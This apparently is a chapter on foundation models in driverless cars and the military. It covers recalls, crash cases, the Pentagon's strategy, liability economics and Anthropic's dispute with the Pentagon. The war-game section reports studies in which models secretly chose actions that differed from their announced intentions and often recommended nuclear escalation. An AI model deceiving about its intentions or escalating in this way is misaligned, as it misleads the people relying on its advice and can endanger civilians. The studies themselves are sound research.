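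## Putting a model to work in vehicles

A driverless car acts within a fraction of a second, before anyone can check its decision, whereas a doctor can correct a model's draft letter before it reaches the patient. Some of the people at risk are pedestrians and road workers, who never chose to use the product.

### How foundation models entered driving

Engineers used to build driving software as a chain of separate parts. One part turned sensor data into a list of objects, another predicted how the objects would move, and another chose the car's path. Programmers decided what information each part passed to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the record for a nearby vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Such a record could easily leave out something important. Waymo, Alphabet's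 robotaxi company, now has its model learn from data how best to represent each object.

In October 2024, Waymo (2024) still described a foundation model for driving as an "opportunity". By December 2025, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), such a model powered its cars, the simulator that tests them and the "critic" that grades their driving. One component of the model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, which works with images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this component can prompt the car to turn round.

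The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller versions to imitate it. Waymo (2026) also said that vision-language models are too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car by themselves.

Some of Waymo's competitors rely more heavily on a single "end-to-end" model that turns sensor data directly into driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this adds risk because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since a simpler design could help newer firms catch up.

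### Why checking each part is no longer enough

With the older design, a tester could check whether one part had detected a bus and whether the next had predicted its movement. In a learned system, the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no predefined meaning, and training adjusts the parts together, so a tester who sees the car make a mistake may not be able to tell which part caused it. Waymo's system still produces some outputs that people can read, such as objects and road layout, and a separate layer of software checks each path the model proposes.

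Parts that each work as intended can also fail in combination. Waymo's cars had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past while its red lights were flashing. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

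Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September and began installing a fix on 5 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo did not attribute the fault to the foundation model in its filing, and a change to hand-written software could have caused a similar one. But testing the old feature and the new predictions separately would probably not have revealed the fault.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

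In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule from the discussion of test length, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no worse. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

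| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row is for a fleet that really is 20 per cent better and a test with an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

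If one death occurs, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a fleet with a death rate 80 per cent lower than that of human drivers would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, so a very safe fleet could easily fail the simplest test, which allows no deaths.

Fleets are much larger now than in 2016, when Google had 55 test cars. A company running 3,000 cars for 100 miles a day each would reach 275 million miles in two and a half years, but after only 11 weeks Waymo began replacing the software that mishandled school buses. Miles driven with older software count towards the total only if the new version is at least as safe, which is what the company needs to test.

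### Public roads and simulators

Because the required distances are so long, a company has a strong reason to start driving on public roads early. Each mile adds evidence and training data, and a mile with a paying passenger also brings in revenue. Other road users bear part of the risk but receive none of the revenue. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. Such studies could produce evidence sooner, but the developer would pay for a smaller share of the harm.

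A simulator can replace some of this driving. Waymo can take a real scene, change the weather or the time of day, and generate the sensor data a car would receive. It can simulate collisions without endangering anyone, and check whether an update has broken something that used to work. An engineer could have a simulated child step out from behind a parked van 100,000 times.

A simulator is much less useful for situations that nobody thought to include. Waymo wrote that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce everything its cars meet when driving alone. Waymo's driver, simulator and critic also all come from the same foundation model, so they could share the same flaws. If the model represents a police officer's hand signals badly, the simulator may show them wrongly and the critic may not detect the car's mistake.

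### Three crashes with earlier systems

Three well-known cases are evidence about companies' incentives, but because they involve older or different technology, they provide little evidence about how safely a foundation model drives.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak oversight of its test drivers. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two people to one. A second person costs the company money on every test mile, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the car.

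In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, part of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which probably hurt the company much more than the $2 million in penalties. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own crashes needs penalties as severe as the suspension, because a company gains the most from staying silent about its worst crashes.

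The Tesla case concerns Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, at 62 miles an hour when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the damages against Tesla included $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million, and Tesla argued that the second amount should be zero because carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers.

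A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

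Waymo owns its cars and has no human driver to blame for a crash. Tesla sells a system that a customer must supervise, so a court may assign much of the fault to the customer. Other things being equal, Tesla therefore has less reason than Waymo to fix a defect when an alert driver could have prevented the crash.

### Recalls and investigations since 2025

Waymo is the clearest case of a company that uses a foundation model and has had to recall its driving software. The remedy in each recall is new software.

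| Recall | What the cars could do | Related events |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drive past a stopped school bus | NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked |
| May 2026 | Slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas |
| June 2026 | Enter a freeway construction zone | Similar incidents followed in November |
| November 2026 | Enter and keep driving in a closed freeway lane | Waymo was still working on the remedy on 20 November |
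| November 2026 | Respond wrongly to people directing traffic | Waymo finished the update on 6 November, after a collision |

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into how Waymo vehicles behave around school buses on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the recall fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

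On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the system had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, in a statement quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides and made changes. In November, three of its cars entered another freeway closure, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in other states too.

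A company might return to freeways before it had fully solved the problem because it was afraid of losing its lead, but even a careful company might do so if its simulator wrongly showed that the fix worked. The official documents don't show which happened here. Either way, a regulator should ask for evidence from cars with a safety driver before it accepts a simulated result as proof of a repair.

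In the most serious open case, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Two federal agencies are investigating.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more advanced assistance system than Autopilot, also relies on learned models, though it is less clear that they count as foundation models. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights, listing 58 incidents that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency is also investigating whether the system detects when glare or dust blocks its cameras and warns the driver in time. That investigation, upgraded in March 2026, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA also opened an investigation into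 Tesla's Cybercab one day after the robotaxi launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), though opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect.

### Whether waiting costs lives

Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so keeping cars that are safer than human drivers off the road also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of their 500 scenarios.

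| | Release early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, because the cars started 20 years sooner and improved as they drove. OpenAI claims that releasing its models allows the same kind of learning. Kalra's husband was then president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, though RAND stated that neither he nor the companies influenced the work.

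Current data support one assumption, that driverless cars can be safer than people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Over that distance, they had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on whether the count covers crashes that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. These are the company's own figures, but the distance exceeds the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show even a 20 per cent improvement in injuries. The average is less informative about freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers only in 2025.

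Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. They had passed 200 million miles by August 2026. Human drivers would have had about two deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate, so the cars can have prevented only about two.

The assumption that cars improve with experience has mixed support. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road. The school-bus fault shows that an update can make a car worse in a particular situation. Adoption has been much slower than in the early scenario, in which consumers could buy driverless cars in 2020.

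Kalra and Groves assume that the first self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers. A developer often cannot know this before release, and Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to measure the cars' safety. Kalra also warned that public anger over a crash could halt the industry, and said the right time to release the cars was somewhere between when they are "just better than average" and when they are "nearly perfect".

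RAND's comparison concerns a 20-year delay, whereas a company deciding whether to finish its tests may face a delay of three months. Suppose a fleet would drive 25 million miles in those months and have 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Waiting would then lead to about 0.2 additional deaths. But if the wider adoption of driverless cars were also delayed by three months, the additional deaths could eventually reach about 6,700, assuming 37,000 road deaths a year and cars that are 90 per cent safer and cover 80 per cent of all travel. The first figure is more accurate if development continues during the tests. A developer that cites RAND to justify skipping them should therefore have to explain why three more months of testing would delay wider adoption.

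### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

European and American regulators step in at different points.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | A national authority must approve the type of vehicle | The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal standards |
| When software changes | A change to an approved function may need new approval | The manufacturer can usually install it without federal approval |
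| After a defect appears | Authorities can demand a correction or withdraw approval | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |

American federal standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. States fill part of the gap. California requires permits for driverless cars, so it could bar Waymo from freeways without waiting for a federal recall.

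Prior approval weakens the incentive to rush, because a company that skips tests may fail to get permission and lose the time it hoped to save. Self-certification lets a company start earlier and relies on recalls and lawsuits to correct its mistakes after other people have borne the risk. But European authorities, like American ones, cannot ask for 275 million miles of driving before the first sale. They have to judge from track tests, simulations, limited road trials and the company's own safety documents, and their decisions will be unreliable if that evidence is weak.

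Prior approval can also slow repairs. A regulator required to examine Waymo's August 2025 update might have caught the school-bus fault, but only if it tested that situation. The same rule could have delayed the fix, which Waymo installed in all 3,067 cars within 12 days. A regulator could avoid some of that delay by letting a company restrict its cars immediately, for example by keeping them away from school buses, while the regulator examines the new software.

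## Putting a model to work in the armed forces

An army largely tests and approves its own equipment, whereas carmakers answer to a road-safety regulator. How thoroughly a military model is tested therefore depends heavily on what the army asks for.

Armed forces use foundation models for office work, intelligence analysis, planning and suggesting targets. The harm from a mistake ranges from time wasted on an office memo to deaths caused by a faulty list of targets, and the people killed may never have heard of the model.

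### How a commercial model reaches the military

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes, from undisputed facts, how one model came into military use. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government. In July 2025 Anthropic also won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

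Officials took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret projects, and they separately approved the security of Claude's cloud service. Those checks show whether the company can protect secrets, but they don't measure how often the model misreads an intelligence report.

The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic has no direct view of how Claude Gov is used, even though developers often defend early release by saying they learn from real use.

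### Why the developer has less to lose

US law can reduce a military supplier's payments for harm almost to zero. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine co-pilot sued over the design of his son's helicopter. The co-pilot had survived a crash at sea but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch should not have opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier does not have to pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

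- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Foreign civilians face barriers too. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims over an Iranian airliner that a US warship had shot down, including claims against the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system.

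How far *Boyle* would protect the developer of a foundation model is unsettled. Developers design commercial models for the general market, and nobody can specify precisely how a model will answer every question. The duty to warn gives a developer some reason to disclose defects, but it covers only dangers the developer knows about, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose.

In the earlier single-developer example, a charge of L = 0 makes releasing now worth 1.6 and testing first worth 0.8. Concern for reputation could make up for some of the missing liability, but secrecy weakens that incentive because other customers may never find out that a model failed in a classified operation. The Business Times opinion piece *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) pointed out that nobody has to disclose what the model did in that war.

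An army has more power than a hospital to correct developers' weak incentives for safety testing, because it can run its own tests and refuse to buy a model that fails them. Those weak incentives therefore matter most when the army is also in a hurry.

### The Pentagon's strategy on speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) in a memo on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Several of his orders affect testing:

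| Order | Likely effect on testing |
|---|---|
| Be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and make this a main criterion for buying them | Some independent reviews will arrive after soldiers have started using the model |
| Rank AI projects by speed and impact | A long test can lower a project's rank |
| Remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification | A new board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute |
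| Put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days | A supplier cannot rule out a lawful use for which it thinks the model is unready |
| Base future funding mainly on how much people use a tool and its effect on missions | Rare failures may not show up in the figures |

METR's quickest review of an Anthropic report took about a month, so the 30-day target leaves little time for outside review. The department could start its own tests earlier if developers gave it access before release.

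The strategy includes both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. One project, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A 30-day deadline is much easier to justify for the first project than for the second.

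### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that held back the rapid deployment of weapons.

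The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes that drop to several factors. POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, reports in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the office also lost its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

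By law, the office must oversee operational testing of major weapons programmes, mostly those above certain cost thresholds. A subscription to a commercial model, or an update to one, may fall below those thresholds. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether explicit rules are needed for smaller and faster programmes.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it applied to weapons, so software that only suggests targets to a person could fall outside it. It was also department policy, which a defence secretary can change without Congress.

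### When delay is dangerous

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race and that soldiers should not have to fight with models that are "months or years old". He also argued that models are becoming more robust, which would make using an old model a risk. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has said the department historically used too little AI.

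This argument is strongest for defensive tools. Suppose a model that identifies incoming drones would save three soldiers a month, and a two-month test has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a defect that would otherwise kill 100 people. Waiting for the test would lead to six deaths but prevent ten on average, so the army should test. If the chance were 1 in 20, waiting would prevent only five deaths on average, and the army should use the model immediately.

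The result also depends on whose lives the army counts. If 90 of those 100 people are foreign civilians and the army counts only its own soldiers, the first test appears to save one life instead of ten. Delay is also less of a disadvantage when an army chooses the date of its own attack, because it can finish checking first.

### Should military models be separate?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and national security had concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected how armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting. Their two main objections to using commercial models were that personal data in the models could help an adversary find and target people, and that a model anyone can study or tamper with gives attackers new ways into military systems. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data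 separate from commercial models.

The evidence on data poisoning supports the concern about tampering, and running a model on a secure military server does not remove what the model has already learned.

In their 2025 paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West wrote that AI companies were replacing established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones. They warned of a race to the bottom and argued that foundation models should meet the same standards as other defence systems.

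Separation has drawbacks, however. The department would have to pay for training a second model, which would probably lag behind the commercial ones. Hegseth's strategy treats private investment in AI as one of America's main advantages over its rivals. Developers also have fewer chances to discover faults in a model with fewer users. A separate American model would do nothing about personal data in the downloadable models that adversaries already have.

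As a compromise, the department could keep using commercial models for office work and require separate training data, or much stronger tests, for targeting. This would make the most dangerous uses safer while keeping the benefits elsewhere, but only if the department stopped staff from using the office model to choose targets.

### What war games have found

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises still allow a model to summarise a crisis and draft the options, so researchers have tested what models recommend.

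In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
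|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, and the table includes only three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one, although the model had already chosen severe nuclear actions.

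Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. But every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to escalate more than they would when advising a real government.

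Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that could escalate. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of those choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

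All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A commander who asked the same question twice might therefore get different advice, and testing each question only once would reveal little. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may be realistic, so the models were not necessarily wrong.

The models in both studies are older than the ones on sale now. The results show that a test of one model is weak evidence about the next, so an army that replaces its models every month would need to repeat such tests every month. The results do not give an error rate for military use.

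### The strike on a school in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises an investigation by Bloomberg.

The US military used AI to plan its strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir. The system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. These reports do not show that Claude suggested the school as a target.

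| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The US military used Claude before the war | Undisputed in court |
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have |
| Claude helped to select targets in Iran | Newspaper reports |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Anonymous officials describing a Pentagon inquiry |
| Claude suggested the school or failed to flag it | No public evidence either way |

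In *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Stan (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei did not know what role Claude had played. That is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see how the department uses its model.

Chennamkulath (2026) notes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the Pentagon has not published its full inquiry. Most public details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, so the many articles that repeat them amount to a single source.

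According to those officials, the first error was an outdated entry in the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images had shown a separating wall by about 2017 and a football field the following year. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system from the one used for targeting.

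People then failed to catch the error. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for vouching for the data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

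The officials also blamed the pace of the campaign. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the preparation that had once taken hours. A faster tool can cause more wrongful deaths without making any new errors itself if reviewers have less time to catch existing ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. Careful reviewers who catch nine of these errors would leave one wrong target on the list, while hurried reviewers who catch half would leave five.

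This does not show that Anthropic or Palantir rushed a release. More likely, the whole process was not tested well enough. Before the war, the department could have put outdated records in a practice list and counted how many the staff and software caught together. After the strike, Palantir added tools that search the intelligence for inconsistencies, and they have already found some, according to a person familiar with the matter. That suggests an automated check was feasible, though not that it would have caught this error.

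A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". Neither the mission's finding nor the anonymous accounts establish that a model made an error.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

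Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic risked losing a large customer by insisting on its limits, a risk OpenAI did not face when it warned about Whisper.

Anthropic could neither enforce the limits technically nor see whether the department obeyed them. A legitimate objection to the limits is also that elected governments should make military decisions, and a company that can veto a lawful use has some power over those decisions. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

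In a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. The department later ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

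Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who counts as a risk under the law | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

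The California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge also found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the government had deployed it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even with good intentions (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). It said that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling concerns one company, but all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. A developer that wants military contracts may now hesitate to build such limits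 into a model, even where its own tests show the model is unreliable.

The case is still open. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned similar rulings before, as he explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

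Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even if Anthropic wins, the department can buy from developers that accept any lawful use. One supplier's limits can therefore keep its own model from being used dangerously, but they cannot stop the army from using a rival's model that is no better tested.

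## Making developers pay for harm

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has its own reason to test. It might pay through the courts, insurance premiums, or the loss of customers and investors. The courts matter most for bystanders, who never bought the product and so can't punish its maker by switching to a rival.

### How large the charge has to be

The table varies the charge L in the two-firm example, where an unsafe model causes harm of 10 and a first mover keeps 80 per cent of the later market.

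| Charge (L) | Developer without a rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Releases now | Both release now |
| 4 to 5.1 | Tests first | Both release now |
| 5.1 to 6.2 | Tests first | Both release now, or both wait |
| Above 6.2 | Tests first | Both wait |

As before, firms still race at a charge of 5 and stop racing at a charge above about 6.2. Between about 5.1 and 6.2, a firm does better by waiting if it trusts its rival to wait, so a believable promise to wait could be enough to end the race.

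The higher charge makes a lone developer too cautious. At L = 6.2, the developer releases immediately only if the risk is below 13.9 per cent, whereas society's threshold is 16.7 per cent. Choi and colleagues would set liability at the level that suits a lone developer and reduce the first-mover advantage separately, but they concede that governments have few ways to reduce it and may need to regulate releases directly.

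L is the average payment over every case in which a model does harm, including those where nobody sues, so courts don't set it directly. If victims recover full damages one time in four, a developer pays an average of 2.5 for harm of 10, and even a lone developer releases early. To raise the average to 5, courts would have to award twice the harm in the cases that succeed. American juries can add punitive damages, as one did against Tesla, but only for serious misconduct.

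### Liability or regulation

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A regulator tells firms in advance what precautions to take. Under liability, firms choose their own precautions and pay if someone is hurt. Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better.

| Consideration | What it favours | How it applies to foundation models |
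|---|---|---|
| Firms know more than regulators about the risk | Liability | Developers know their own models best |
| Firms cannot pay for all the harm | Regulation | True of a catastrophe, and of small developers |
| Victims may not sue | Regulation | Likely when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace |
| Running the system costs money | Usually liability, since courts act only after harm | Unclear, because lawsuits over AI are slow and technical |

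Shavell concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is enough by itself and that a mixture of the two is generally best for society. For foundation models, the argument that developers should be liable because they know more about the risks is weakened by Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that a developer that is sure its model is safe will ignore any charge for harm.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell examined firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the lone developer in the example has assets of only 3. It expects 1.0 from releasing now and 0.8 from testing first, so it releases early even without a rival. It would make the same choice whether the legal charge were 5 or 500, because it cannot lose more than its assets.

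The liability rule can affect whether a firm that cannot pay the full charge for harm tests its model before release. Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. Suppose the test catches 85 per cent of unsafe models, the charge is 5 and the firm has assets of 4.5. Under strict liability, the firm expects 0.70 from releasing now and about 0.67 from testing first, because it might still have to pay for a defect the test missed, so it releases now. Under negligence, a firm that tested properly owes nothing for a missed defect, so testing first is worth 0.80 and the firm tests before release.

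OpenAI could pay an award like the $243 million against Tesla many times over. Its estimated valuation had passed $850 billion when Florida sued it in June 2026, according to Fox Business. But a valuation isn't cash, and it would collapse after a disaster. If a model did $10 trillion of harm and its developer could raise $500 billion, the developer would pay for 5 per cent of the harm, not the half required in the example. A small firm that publishes downloadable weights might be unable to pay for even one serious injury.

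In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for near misses, because they could not collect full damages after a catastrophe. Suppose a release did $1 million of harm but also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from that disaster is $100 million, so the court would add a sum based on that figure to the $1 million claim. However, developers cannot estimate such a probability reliably, and a jury would have to choose between rival experts' guesses.

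### What a victim has to prove

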